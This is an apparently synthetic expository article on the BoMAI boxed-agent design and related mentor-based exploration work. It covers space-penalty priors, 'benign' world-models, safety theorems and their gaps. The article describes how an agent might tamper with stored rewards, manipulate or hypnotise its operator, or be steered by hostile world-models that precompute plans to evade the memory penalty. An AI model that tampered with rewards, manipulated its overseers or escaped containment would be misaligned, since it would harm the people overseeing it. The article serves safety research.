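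A sealed room can be in only finitely many states, so a world-model can simulate the true environment during an episode with finite memory. The outside world may be far more complicated, but the world-model can leave it frozen until the episode is over. A stored-reward model can't do this, because it must output the last reward before the episode ends, and in that model the reward depends on what the operator does after leaving. It therefore has to compute the operator's departure and its consequences in advance, on the ℓ cells. An agent whose world-model keeps the outside world frozen doesn't expect to gain reward by changing it.

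### What a memory cell costs

In the 2020 version of the design, Cohen and colleagues make the prior weight of a world-model proportional to β^ℓ, where the space penalty β is between 0 and 1. They leave open how the weight depends on the rest of the machine.

Suppose a given-reward model needs 1,000 cells and a stored-reward model needs 1,010. If they are otherwise equal, the prior odds in favour of the given-reward model are 1/β^10, which is 1,024 to 1 for β = 0.5 and ten billion to 1 for β = 0.1. The two models predict the same data until someone tampers, so the odds stay the same until then.

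Observations change the odds between world-models that predict differently. If each observation is twice as likely under the larger model, 11 observations outweigh a ten-cell penalty at β = 0.5, and 34 outweigh it at β = 0.1. The penalty therefore delays the discovery of an accurate world-model but does not prevent it. A smaller β lengthens the delay, which requires more of the mentor's time.

A machine can also store information without using any tape. At each moment it is in one of S internal states, and its rules depend on which. A machine with 1,024 states can remember ten bits this way. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues therefore define the space of a world-model as ℓ + log2(S), so that doubling the number of states costs as much as adding a cell. The prior weight is then proportional to

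β^(ℓ + log2 S) / (S² · N_S)

where N_S is the number of machines with S states. Dividing by N_S splits the weight among all the machines with that many states, and the factor S² helps keep the entropy of the prior finite. The theorems about learning from the mentor need finite entropy.

### Benign world-models

A safety theorem needs a definition of the harmless world-models. A first attempt might call a world-model benign if its rewards in an episode are not caused by outside events that the episode's actions caused. But Cohen and colleagues note that this confuses two kinds of thing. A world-model's output is a number printed by a program, and no event in the real world causes it. They connect programs to the world in three steps:

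1. A real-world feature is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the real world, such as the reward the operator has just typed. It must have a value at least once between any two of BoMAI's actions.
2. A world-model models a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its printed rewards have exactly the same probabilities as the feature would have in the real world. Maximising reward inside the world-model is then the same as maximising the feature in reality.
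3. A world-model is benign if it models some feature that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions.

The given-reward model is benign because what the operator types in the closed room does not depend on anything the episode has caused outside. A world-model is not benign if its feature depends on outside events caused by the episode, or if it models nothing recognisable.

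The definition is still informal. Cohen and colleagues do not define a "state of the real world", and say that a precise construction would be an enormous project but possible in principle. The definition also depends on which features it allows. If the world is deterministic, today's state already determines the number that a memory cell will hold next week. A forecast of that number would then count as a feature of today's world, and it would not depend on any outside event that the episode had yet caused, so the stored-reward model would count as benign. To exclude that model, the definition has to restrict features to ordinary facts about the present moment, and it is hard to specify which facts are ordinary.

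BoMAI can be harmful in the everyday sense even when its world-model is clearly benign. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, objected to the word "benign". His example was an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI will answer no, because a frightened operator would leave and the remaining rewards would be 0. A benign world-model correctly predicts that loss of reward. Cohen accepted that BoMAI can perform only tasks that an operator can score without leaving.

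Dai was more worried about manipulation. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that, if episodes and answers were long enough, the best way to earn reward would be something like hypnotising the operator or giving them a worldview that made them generous. The operator might then leave the room and spread a very persuasive bad idea, even though the agent had not chosen the idea for that purpose. Cohen replied that surprising outcomes like human extinction are unlikely unless something is optimising for them, and that designers could respond to manipulation by adding a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode. Dai answered that repeated fixes like this make it more likely that someone eventually encounters a catastrophic form of manipulation. They did not settle the disagreement, but Cohen now claims only that the agent is "unambitious", and he changed the paper's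 title to match.

Another commenter asked how the agent would avoid simulating large numbers of suffering beings inside its world-models. Cohen answered that the agent would not avoid this, and that someone would have to add this feature.

### The Eventual Benignity theorem

A world-model is ε-accurate on-policy after episode i if the probability it assigns to every future event, under the agent's policy, is within ε of the true probability. This covers the whole future, so a world-model that will make a serious on-policy error in ten years is not ε-accurate now. The true environment μ stands here for any perfectly accurate world-model in the class.

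The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, every world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy and not benign uses more space than μ. Cohen and colleagues reason that an accurate world-model has to simulate the room anyway, and simulating the outside world as well takes extra memory.

A lemma then covers all world-models that use more space than μ, benign or not. By this lemma, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the most probable world-model uses no more space than μ.

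The proof combines all the larger world-models into one, ρ, which averages their predictions weighted by prior. One of them can be the most probable world-model only if ρ has at least as much posterior weight as μ, which means that ρ assigned the data at least w(μ)/w(ρ) times the probability that μ did. When the data come from μ, the chance that ρ ever assigns them at least c times the probability that μ does is at most 1/c. The chance that a larger world-model is ever the most probable is therefore at most w(ρ)/w(μ), which tends to 0 as β does.

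Suppose, for example, that the class has one world-model for each tape length ℓ, with weight proportional to β^ℓ. The world-models with longer tapes than μ then have a combined weight of β/(1 − β) times the weight of μ.

| β | Chance that a larger world-model is ever on top |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | at most 11% |
| 0.01 | at most 1.01% |
| 0.001 | at most 0.1% |

If there were a million world-models at each longer length, each with the same weight as before, the bound would be a million times larger, and β would have to be about 0.00000001 to bring it down to 1%. The real class contains far more than a million machines of any substantial size. The required β also depends on how much space and how many states μ uses, and nobody knows either. A designer can therefore be sure that a small enough β exists, but cannot calculate it.

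The Eventual Benignity theorem says that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI always plans with a benign world-model. Its proof combines three events:

- **Accuracy.** From some episode onwards, the most probable world-model is ε-accurate on-policy. Hutter proved in 2009 that this has probability 1 under prior support.
- **Extra space.** Every ε-accurate world-model that is not benign uses more space than μ. This has probability 1 by the Space Requirements Assumption.
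- **A small model on top.** From some episode onwards, the most probable world-model uses no more space than μ. By the lemma, this has a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose all three events occur, and take any episode late enough for both "from some episode onwards" conditions to hold. If the most probable world-model were not benign, it would be accurate, so it would use more space than μ. But the most probable world-model uses no more space than μ, so it must be benign. Since two of the events have probability 1, the chance of eventual benignity is at least the chance of the third. If β is small enough to make that chance 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that BoMAI eventually plans with benign world-models.

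Hutter's result and the lemma are proved, but neither is specifically about safety. Only the assumption connects small memory with harmlessness. The theorem also gives no bound on how many episodes pass before benignity begins.

### Evidence from ten simulated tasks

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks, using its public leaderboard as of September 2019. For each task, they considered the neural-network agents that scored above the median and chose the one that seemed to need the least memory, measured by the width of its widest hidden layer. They measured a task's size by the number of variables in its state. They excluded tasks where the agent saw only raw pixels, which left ten tasks.

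Larger tasks generally went with wider networks. Balancing a pole on a cart has 4 state variables, and the narrowest network had a width of 24. Landing a spacecraft has 8, and two versions of the task used widths of 64 and 128. Teaching a two-legged robot to walk has 24, and the widths were 400 on easy ground and 1,600 on hard ground.

This is weak evidence for the assumption, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They mainly wanted to show that researchers could test it. The tasks are unrelated, whereas the assumption is about a room and the same room plus the outside world. A closer test would measure whether modelling an environment takes less memory than modelling a larger environment that contains it. They found no existing data on that.

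The measurements also don't isolate the effect of size. The two walking tasks have the same number of state variables, but one network is four times as wide as the other, presumably because its task has more difficult terrain. The network for a pendulum with 3 variables had a width of 8, while the one for a car on a hill with 2 variables had a width of 20. Programmers chose these widths, and nobody checked whether narrower networks would have worked. The assumption is also about prediction, and a network can select good actions without predicting anything. Even a perfect experiment on trained networks would cover only a few of the programs in BoMAI's class, and the assumption has to hold for all of them.

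### How a harmful model could save space

The assumption compares the true environment μ, which must predict the room perfectly, with harmful world-models that only have to be accurate to within ε. A harmful model could save some cells by simulating the room a little less precisely and use them for a crude forecast of the outside world. If ε allows it to save 30 cells and the forecast takes 20, the harmful model is smaller than μ and the assumption fails for that ε. The assumption is that such savings run out as ε shrinks. This is plausible, but no one has proved it.

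The forecast may also require fewer computing resources than it seems to. The AI researcher David Krueger won a prize for pointing out, in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, that a world-model could reuse its simulation of a human's thoughts to simulate future events. Cohen had a different prior at the time, but the point also applies to the new one, because any accurate world-model has to simulate the operator, whose brain already contains a compact representation of the outside world.

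A world-model can also do much of its computation between episodes, when it has unlimited memory. It could then simulate many possible futures and keep only the result. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, an episode has 1,048,576 possible action sequences. A table with one bit per sequence, recording whether it leads to successful tampering, would take about a million cells. But if only one sequence works, 20 cells are enough to record it. At β = 0.1, 20 extra cells still reduce the prior weight by a factor of 10^20, so the penalty remains effective. However, the gap between harmless and harmful models may be a few dozen cells instead of the size of the world, and a harmful model that used a few dozen fewer cells elsewhere would close it.

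An earlier version of BoMAI had already failed because of precomputation. The prior in the 2019 post favoured machines with short descriptions and penalised the number of steps they ran in an episode. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, supposed that an honest simulation of physics takes at least 10^15 steps and that β is below 0.999. The penalty then divides the simulation's weight by at least e^(10^12). But a slightly longer description could specify a machine that simulates physics, calculates the predictions for the first N episodes in advance, and stores them in a table. The prior penalised the length of this description but not the time spent producing the table, so the tabulated version received vastly more weight. Christiano estimated that the speed penalty would begin to matter only when N exceeded a value of the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function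 a computer can calculate.

Cohen had not noticed how bad this problem was before the limit is reached. He first made the prior depend on the number of states in the machine. By February 2020 he had replaced that prior with the space penalty, which also removed the need for an "amnesia antechamber" in the physical design. In the new class, a table of predictions has to fit on the ℓ-cell tape or in the machine's states, and the prior gives less weight to machines that use more of either.

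### Before the limit

Christiano also questioned whether a theorem about the limit needed a special prior. If BoMAI acts on the stored-reward model and tries to tamper, the stored-reward and given-reward models predict different outcomes, and the wrong one loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times before the wrong model drops out, so BoMAI would eventually stop trying to tamper even without a penalty, provided that the attempts did no irreversible damage.

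Cohen replied in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that he wanted a proof that did not rely on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. With the penalty, the agent comes to have the right beliefs about tampering without ever testing them, which is an advantage over trial and error. But Christiano was not convinced that the penalty achieved this in general. He said that many things resemble the stored-reward problem, and that the theorem might exclude some of them only by letting the agent make finitely many mistakes.

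The proof partly supports both positions. The lemma's bound holds from the first episode, so with a small enough β, world-models larger than μ probably never guide the agent. If the assumption is right, the stored-reward model is one of these. But the assumption applies only to accurate world-models. The proof doesn't rule out that BoMAI, while still learning, will plan with a world-model that is small, inaccurate and not benign.

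Cohen considered letting the mentor choose every action in the first E episodes. In the 2019 version, this phase could last until the prior had excluded the stored-reward model. It could not last until the agent's predictions were accurate, because BoMAI learns to predict the results of its own actions only once it starts to act, and a larger E just postpones that. Cohen argued that an agent in this period has to be confused to be dangerous, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. He could not think of a world-model that was both dangerous and likely to be ranked first, but he gave this little weight because he had taken months to notice the stored-reward problem.

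Cohen and colleagues also argue intuitively that if an agent ends up unambitious with a probability close to 1, this is unlikely to be an accident, so the same forces probably act throughout its life. They admit that this is hand-waving. The argument is also weaker than it looks, because the theorem would still hold if BoMAI made a thousand disastrous plans first, as long as BoMAI and its operators were still there to continue the experiment.

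### Hypotheses with aims of their own

The most unusual objection concerns world-models that contain intelligent beings. Christiano had argued in an earlier post that the simplest program that predicts a stream of data may not be a physical model of where the data come from. His argument is about universal priors such as AIXI's, which favour short programs. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A short program can specify simple laws of physics and a starting state. If it runs for long enough, intelligent life may evolve in the simulated universe.
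2. Some of these beings may realise that agents elsewhere make important decisions by using a universal prior, and that such agents trust programs that predict their data well.
3. The beings can then try to control what their own universe "outputs" when someone reads it as a prediction. They predict the agent's data accurately, and the program that contains them gains weight.
4. Once the agent relies on this program, the beings change a prediction at a moment when the change serves their own aims.

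The forum discussion calls such beings consequentialists, because they choose predictions for their consequences. They matter only if their program is about as short as a harmless one. A harmless physical model has to specify the laws of nature and the location of BoMAI's room in the universe. Suppose the laws take 300 bits and the location takes 150. A universe of consequentialists might also take 300 bits for its laws, but only 120 for where to read the output, because the beings would write in a place that is easy to specify. The consequentialists' program is then 30 bits shorter, so its prior weight is about a billion times larger. More data won't reduce this advantage as long as the beings predict accurately.

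These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones. Hostile programs could be shorter because the beings can work out by reasoning what an honest model has to contain explicitly. They can concentrate on places where an agent is using a universal prior to make a high-stakes decision, and draw conclusions from which version of the prior it uses.

Dai raised a related possibility, for which Cohen paid his largest prize, $120. An ordinary computer may need exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics. Under a prior that penalised running time, an exact simulation of the real world might therefore have so little weight that an alien superintelligence, which ran efficiently and predicted the world using shortcuts, could outweigh it. Cohen answered that this did not threaten the theorems, since the true environment would still have some weight, and that a designer could penalise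 slowness less. The problem is less serious for the later prior, which penalises memory use rather than running time, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum system in a modest amount of memory if it may take exponentially long.

One of Cohen's two replies to Christiano's argument was that BoMAI plans with the single most probable world-model. Suppose an honest model has 10% of the posterior weight and 90 hostile ones have 1% each. The hostile models would have most of the influence over an agent that averages over its world-models, and Cohen thought that even 2% of the weight might be enough for consequentialists to take over the world. BoMAI would use the honest model, because the hostile models cannot combine their weights.

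His other reply was that the beings' methods for predicting well would probably be simple. A program could then use these methods directly. The honest program would be favoured because it would be shorter than one that also had to produce a civilisation with particular aims.

Christiano disagreed with both. He saw no reason for the methods to be simple, since they involve judgements about which observers exist and which decisions matter. He also thought that if the argument works at all, the simplest program will usually be one that contains consequentialists, so choosing the single best program does not help. The two left it as a difference of intuition. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen put the chance that consequentialists would dominate his original prior before the limit at perhaps one in five. He called this very high for practical purposes and conceded the point.

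That estimate was for a prior he has since abandoned, but a version of the argument still applies under the space penalty. A hostile world-model can simulate an entire civilisation on the unlimited tape between episodes, where memory use is not penalised. The ℓ-cell tape then needs to hold only the predictor that the simulated beings prepare for the next episode. The Space Requirements Assumption implies that such a predictor, if it is accurate but not benign, takes more space than μ. The assumption was justified on the grounds that simulating the outside world during an episode takes extra memory, but these beings do their thinking before the episode starts.

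A world-model could also match the true environment for 10,000 episodes and then predict a reward of 1 for printing a certain text. It needs some extra rules to recognise the chosen episode, but no extra tape. If μ has 1,000 states and this world-model has 1,010, the space penalty at β = 0.1 lowers its weight by only about 3%, although the prior also penalises it for having more states. If it has the highest weight when that episode arrives, BoMAI prints the text. The world-model loses its weight once the operator types a different reward, but by then the operator has already read the text.

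The same concern applies to practical systems that learn to predict instead of searching through all programs. Cohen acknowledged that replacing BoMAI's exhaustive planning with a faster method might allow "optimization daemons" to arise, meaning parts of a system that pursue goals of their own. Christiano asked whether this problem would be much easier to avoid in a system trained to predict than in one trained to act. He would have bet at even odds that it would not be much easier, but not at two to one.

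## When to ask a mentor in an environment with traps

A prior that favours harmless world-models shapes what an agent believes, but the agent must still learn which actions earn reward. It cannot safely do this alone in an environment with traps, and a mentor's time is limited.

### Why a learner needs help

Suppose an agent faces the button for T steps, without episodes. If A is true, pressing immediately earns T − 5 and never pressing earns 0.5T, so never pressing loses 0.5T − 5. If B is true, pressing immediately loses 0.5T. Over 1,000 steps, these losses are 495 and 500.

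Waiting before pressing does not help. A and B produce the same data until the press, so the agent has to follow the same plan in both. If it presses after s steps, with at least five steps left, it loses 0.5s in A and 0.5(T − s) in B, which adds up to 0.5T for any such s. Randomizing only averages over plans, and the two expected losses always add up to at least 0.5T − 5. For T = 1,000, an agent without a mentor therefore expects to lose at least 247.5 in one of the two worlds, and this minimum grows linearly with T.

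*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments in which the agent cannot even wait. In the first, one action earns 1 per step and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions swap roles, so an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to gamble on its first step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and groups the ways around it by whether they assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, knows in advance what is dangerous, or can get help.

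Most theorists assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, sometimes only implicitly, by measuring regret from the agent's own history. Kosoy points out that in broad enough classes of environments, algorithms with low regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, an agent that picks one of its two actions at random on 1% of steps has a 0.5% chance per step of pressing the button by accident. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that it presses the button at least once is 99.3%.

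Kosoy lets the agent consult a person because much of what people know about danger is intuitive and hard to formalise. If someone could write this knowledge down, it would solve the problem.

### Why thorough exploration is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that agents which explore enough to become optimal also run into whatever disasters are available. Their theorem covers strongly asymptotically optimal agents, whose value converges to the best achievable value from wherever they are, in every computable environment. It uses four definitions:

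- A **context** is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with a reward of 0.5. The contexts in the theorem are ones that a program can recognise.
- An **event** is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent presses the button.
- An event is **accessible infinitely often** if some context keeps recurring from which a computable policy, followed for k steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. Otherwise the event becomes **inaccessible**.
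- The **No Heaven Assumption** is that in the true environment the agent's value never approaches 1, so no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. Occasional maximal rewards are allowed.

Under this assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The paper's title refers to the agent's destruction. If that event becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself, and it would have to lose most of its power to act to lose every such way. The theorem also applies to events in which the agent destroys something else.

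The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n − 1 times, although the context for trying it keeps recurring.
2. Imagine an environment that matches the true one until the nth try and then pays a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to become optimal in it too.
3. The agent never makes the nth try, so it sees the same data in both environments. In the imagined one it keeps passing up a value of 1, while its own value stays below 1 by a margin that does not vanish.
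4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment, which contradicts the premise. So it must try every course of action infinitely often.
5. If each try causes the event with a probability of at least ε, the chance that the event has not happened after n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1%, this is below 0.005% after 1,000 tries.

The button is a simpler example of the same thing. If the agent is far-sighted enough that pressing the button is the best action in A, it must eventually press it to be optimal in A. An agent that does this also presses the button in B, because it cannot tell A from B before pressing.

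The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which only have to be optimal on average over time, because an event may fail to happen if the opportunities for it become rare enough. One such agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws a world-model at random according to the posterior weights and acts for a while as if that model were true. With a weight of 0.9 on A, it has a 90% chance of pressing the button after the first draw.

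AIXI escapes the theorem because it is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else earns 0 forever. The prior is 0.5 on "forever", 0.25 on a switch at the very start, and the rest on later switches. Trying the second action once at the start is worth

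0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries the action at step 100 and receives 0, the weight on "forever" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, and the agent settles for 0.5 even though it may be missing a reward of 1 per step.

This seems sensible, but it does not protect the agent from traps, since a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 still presses the button.

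The theorem relies on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, including those where the nth try leads to an arbitrary heaven. A designer could exclude these environments from the model class, but might also exclude the true environment. Alternatively, the designer could require less than optimality.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues choose the less demanding goal of doing at least as well as a mentor, who need not be an expert. Their agent, Mentee, has a discounted objective and no episodes. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward in the Bayes mixture. When it explores, the mentor chooses the action.

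Mentee asks more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Some facts emerge only if the mentor acts for many steps in a row, so the agent considers periods of every length m. Its probability of asking at a given step is the sum, over every m ≥ 1 and every k from 0 to m − 1, of

1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, (η/m) · IG(m, k))

where IG(m, k) is the information that the agent, k steps ago, expected to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a positive constant. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so the sum is a valid probability. Including estimates from the last few steps keeps this probability up long enough for the mentor to act m times in a row.

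If the effective horizon stays bounded, as it does for any fixed γ below 1, then with probability 1 Mentee's probability of asking the mentor tends to 0 and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. However, the safety result covers only Mentee's exploration, and only if the mentor is safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on its own.

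An approximation of Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

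The test favoured Mentee in one respect, by giving it good reason to keep to cells that the mentor had already shown to be safe. Mentee's prior gave every unvisited cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, and the penalty for a trap was 30 per step, while the reward from a dispenser was at most 1. In the button problem, the prior is optimistic, and the same kind of agent enters the trap.

### BoMAI's asking rule

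BoMAI can use a simpler rule because it only ever plans to the end of an episode. At the start of each episode, it hands the whole episode to the mentor with probability

p = min(1, η · IG)

and otherwise acts for itself throughout. IG is the information it expects to gain if the mentor takes over. To calculate it, BoMAI needs a class of policies that the mentor might be following, with a prior over them as well as over world-models. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only after episodes in which the mentor acted.

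For each possible course of the episode, the information gained is

sum over every pair (ν, π) of w′(ν, π) · ln[ w′(ν, π) / w(ν, π) ]

where w(ν, π) is the weight of a world-model and a mentor policy before the episode and w′(ν, π) is the weight afterwards. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the episode changes no beliefs and positive otherwise. IG is its average over everything BoMAI thinks might happen.

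In the button example with 12-step episodes and the usual 0.9 on A, suppose BoMAI considers two mentor policies equally likely: pressing the button at the start of every episode and never pressing it.

| What happens in the episode | Probability | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor does not press | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Mentor presses, rewards arrive | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Mentor presses, no rewards | 0.05 | 3.00 |

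The average is 0.856, so with η = 1 BoMAI asks with a probability of 85.6%.

Suppose B is true, the mentor knows this, and BoMAI asks. The mentor waits for the whole episode. BoMAI learns that the mentor never presses, but its weight on A is still 0.9, because waiting has the same result in both world-models. It expects to learn nothing more from the mentor, so its asking probability drops to 0. In the next episode it plans using A, where pressing is worth 7 and waiting 6, so it presses and ends up in the trap that the mentor had avoided.

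BoMAI does not treat the mentor's avoidance of the button as a warning, because its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the world. A person who saw the mentor leave the button alone would wonder whether pressing it was dangerous. Kosoy's agent can make that inference because each of its hypotheses specifies both an environment and how the mentor behaves in it. This approach requires that the mentor never take an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it have more than some minimum chance of taking an action that is best in the long run.

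Suppose the mentor would press the button with a probability of 20% at each step in A, and never in B. If the mentor waits 20 times, the weight on A falls from 0.9 to about 0.09. Kosoy's agent is also protected in the meantime, because it takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. It therefore cannot press the button before it has ruled out B.

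### Why the asking dies out

BoMAI's rule does limit how much of the mentor's time it uses. The first of its four intelligence theorems, called Limited Exploration, assumes prior support for both the true environment μ and the mentor's true policy π^h. It also needs the prior to have finite entropy. Entropy measures the agent's initial uncertainty:

Ent(w) = sum over every pair (ν, π) of w(ν, π) · ln[ 1 / w(ν, π) ]

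If p(i) is the probability of asking in episode i, then

expected value of [ p(1)² + p(2)² + … ] ≤ η · Ent(w) / ( w(π^h) · w(μ) )

The proof first bounds the sum under the agent's own beliefs and then converts that into a bound for the true world:

1. Since p(i) is at most η · IG(i), its square is at most η · p(i) · IG(i).
2. With probability p(i) the mentor takes over, and the agent then gains IG(i) on average. If the mentor does not take over, the agent's expected gain is at least 0. So p(i) · IG(i) is at most the information that the agent expects to gain in episode i overall.
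3. These expected gains cannot add up to more than Ent(w). Each gain is an average of logarithms of the ratio between a new weight and an old one. Over successive episodes the intermediate weights cancel, leaving the final weight divided by the prior weight. The final weight is at most 1, so the total is at most the average of ln(1/w), which is the entropy.
4. Under the agent's own beliefs, the expected sum of squares is therefore at most η · Ent(w).
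5. This expectation is a weighted average over all pairs of world-model and mentor policy. No term in it is negative, and the true pair contributes its own expected sum multiplied by w(π^h) · w(μ). Dividing by that weight gives the bound.

In the button example with η = 1, the entropy is 0.325 for the world-models and 0.693 for the mentor's policies, or 1.018 in total. If B is true and the mentor never presses, the true pair has weight 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the bound is about 20. The actual expected sum is about 0.83, so the bound is loose even in a tiny problem.

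A finite sum of squares means that p(i) goes to 0 with probability 1, but the agent may still ask infinitely often. If p(i) = 1/i, the squares add up to about 1.64, while the expected number of requests reaches 14 after a million episodes and grows without limit. If the bound is C, the expected number of requests in the first N episodes is at most √(N · C). For C = 20, that is about 450 in 10,000 episodes.

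Cohen and colleagues say the result essentially means that the expected asking probability shrinks faster than 1/√i. However, the bound also permits increasingly rare spikes. The sum of squared probabilities can be finite even if the probability is 1/j in episode 2^j for every j.

### From accurate predictions to the mentor's reward

BoMAI plans with the most probable world-model. Two further theorems show that, with probability 1, this model's predictions for an episode converge to the truth, both when the mentor acts and when BoMAI follows its own plan.

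For the mentor's episodes, the proof shows that a wrong prediction would make BoMAI ask. If the most probable world-model is wrong by at least ε about the probability of some course of the episode, then seeing that course would shift the posterior by a minimum amount. The agent therefore expects to gain information, and its asking probability is at least

min( 1, ½ · η · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))² )

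where z is the lowest posterior weight that the true pair ever reaches. Cohen and colleagues prove that z is above 0 with probability 1. If errors of size ε kept recurring, the asking probability would keep returning to at least this positive level, which Limited Exploration rules out.

For BoMAI's own plan, the proof uses Hutter's 2009 result on the most probable world-model, which the Eventual Benignity theorem also relies on. That result covers BoMAI's overall behaviour, which is a mixture of its own plan and the mentor's choices. Since the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero, BoMAI's own plan eventually makes up more than half of the mixture, so large errors about the plan would cause errors about the mixture.

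The fourth theorem, Human-Level Intelligence, compares the rewards:

true value of BoMAI's plan ≈ estimated value of BoMAI's plan ≥ estimated value of the mentor's policy ≈ true value of the mentor's policy

The inequality in the middle holds because BoMAI picks the plan with the highest estimated value, and the mentor's policy is one of the options. If the estimates for BoMAI's plan and the mentor's policy are both within 0.1 of the true values, BoMAI's plan can be at most 0.2 worse than the mentor's. The possible shortfall shrinks to 0 as the errors do.

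Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to become far better than its mentor, because they doubt that any human learns everything possible from their observations. This is speculation, and the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will match its mentor. Like Ebtekar and Cohen's regret bound, the theorem compares BoMAI with the mentor from BoMAI's current position, so it still holds after BoMAI has pressed the button in B.

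### Paying for safety with supervision

The bound on asking has the weight of the truth in its denominator, so it rises as that weight falls. With a million equally weighted world-models and a known mentor policy, the entropy is 13.8 and the bound is 13.8 million times η. Doubling the number of world-models barely changes the entropy but halves the weight of the truth, so the bound roughly doubles. Enlarging the class of mentor policies has the same effect, and that class must contain an exact description of how a particular person behaves.

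The space penalty β has a stronger effect. A small β makes BoMAI unlikely ever to plan with a world-model larger than the true one, but it also penalises the true one for the memory it needs. Suppose there is one world-model for each tape length (0, 1, 2 and so on), the true one needs 10 cells, the agent knows the mentor's policy, and η = 1.

| β | Chance that a larger world-model is ever on top | Prior weight of the truth | Bound on the sum of squared asking probabilities |
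|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at most 100% | 0.0005 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | at most 11% | 9 × 10^−11 | 4 × 10^9 |
| 0.01 | at most 1.01% | 10^−20 | 6 × 10^18 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the safety bound about eleven times better and the supervision bound more than a billion times worse. A world-model that could simulate a room with a person in it would need far more than 10 cells.

The agent may take up much less of the mentor's time than these figures suggest, because they are only upper bounds. The huge factor enters in the last step of the proof, which covers even the case where the agent considered the truth almost impossible. If the environment and the mentor were drawn from the agent's prior, the bound would be η · Ent(w), which in this example falls as β shrinks. The evidence needed to overcome a low prior weight also grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(μ), so lowering the weight from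 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles it. But the proof does not turn this into a better guarantee, so a designer who chooses β for safety has no useful limit on how much of the mentor's time the agent will take.

Lowering η does not remove the problem. Dividing η by 10 divides the bound by 10, but it also allows the asking probability to be ten times lower for a prediction error of the same size. The agent asks less because it responds less to its own uncertainty.

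Cohen and colleagues note that many copies of BoMAI could eventually share one mentor. The operators could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, losing only the guarantee of further improvement.

### What the rule leaves open

The reward theorem gives no rate, and the limit of √(N · C) requests is too loose to be useful. If the true pair has a prior weight of 2^(−1,000), the limit exceeds N until N is around 10^301, so for any practical number of episodes BoMAI could ask in every episode without exceeding it.

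An engineer also cannot tell from a low asking probability how wrong the agent still is. With η = 1, z = 0.5 and a prediction error of ε = 0.1, the asking probability might be as low as 1 in 60,000. With z = 0.01, it might be about 1 in 8 billion. BoMAI can calculate its asking probability, but z depends on the true world-model and mentor policy, which it is still trying to learn. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot determine how its expected information gain limits its prediction error.

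The guarantee also doesn't cover the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor presses the button in B, BoMAI is caught in the trap but still matches the mentor perfectly. In the paper on Mentee, Cohen and colleagues say that the designer must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster in question, so an agent that flies needs a pilot as its mentor and one that performs surgery needs a surgeon. Even a good pilot may do badly when asked to take over in a situation that only the agent's odd choices could have produced.

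A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues would prefer this if the mentor could recognise the dangers, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they think that in complex environments, some of the most dangerous plans are so intricate and unfamiliar that a person would neither carry them out nor recognise them as dangerous. A mentor who chooses the actions avoids such plans without having to understand them, but only until the agent goes back to acting for itself.

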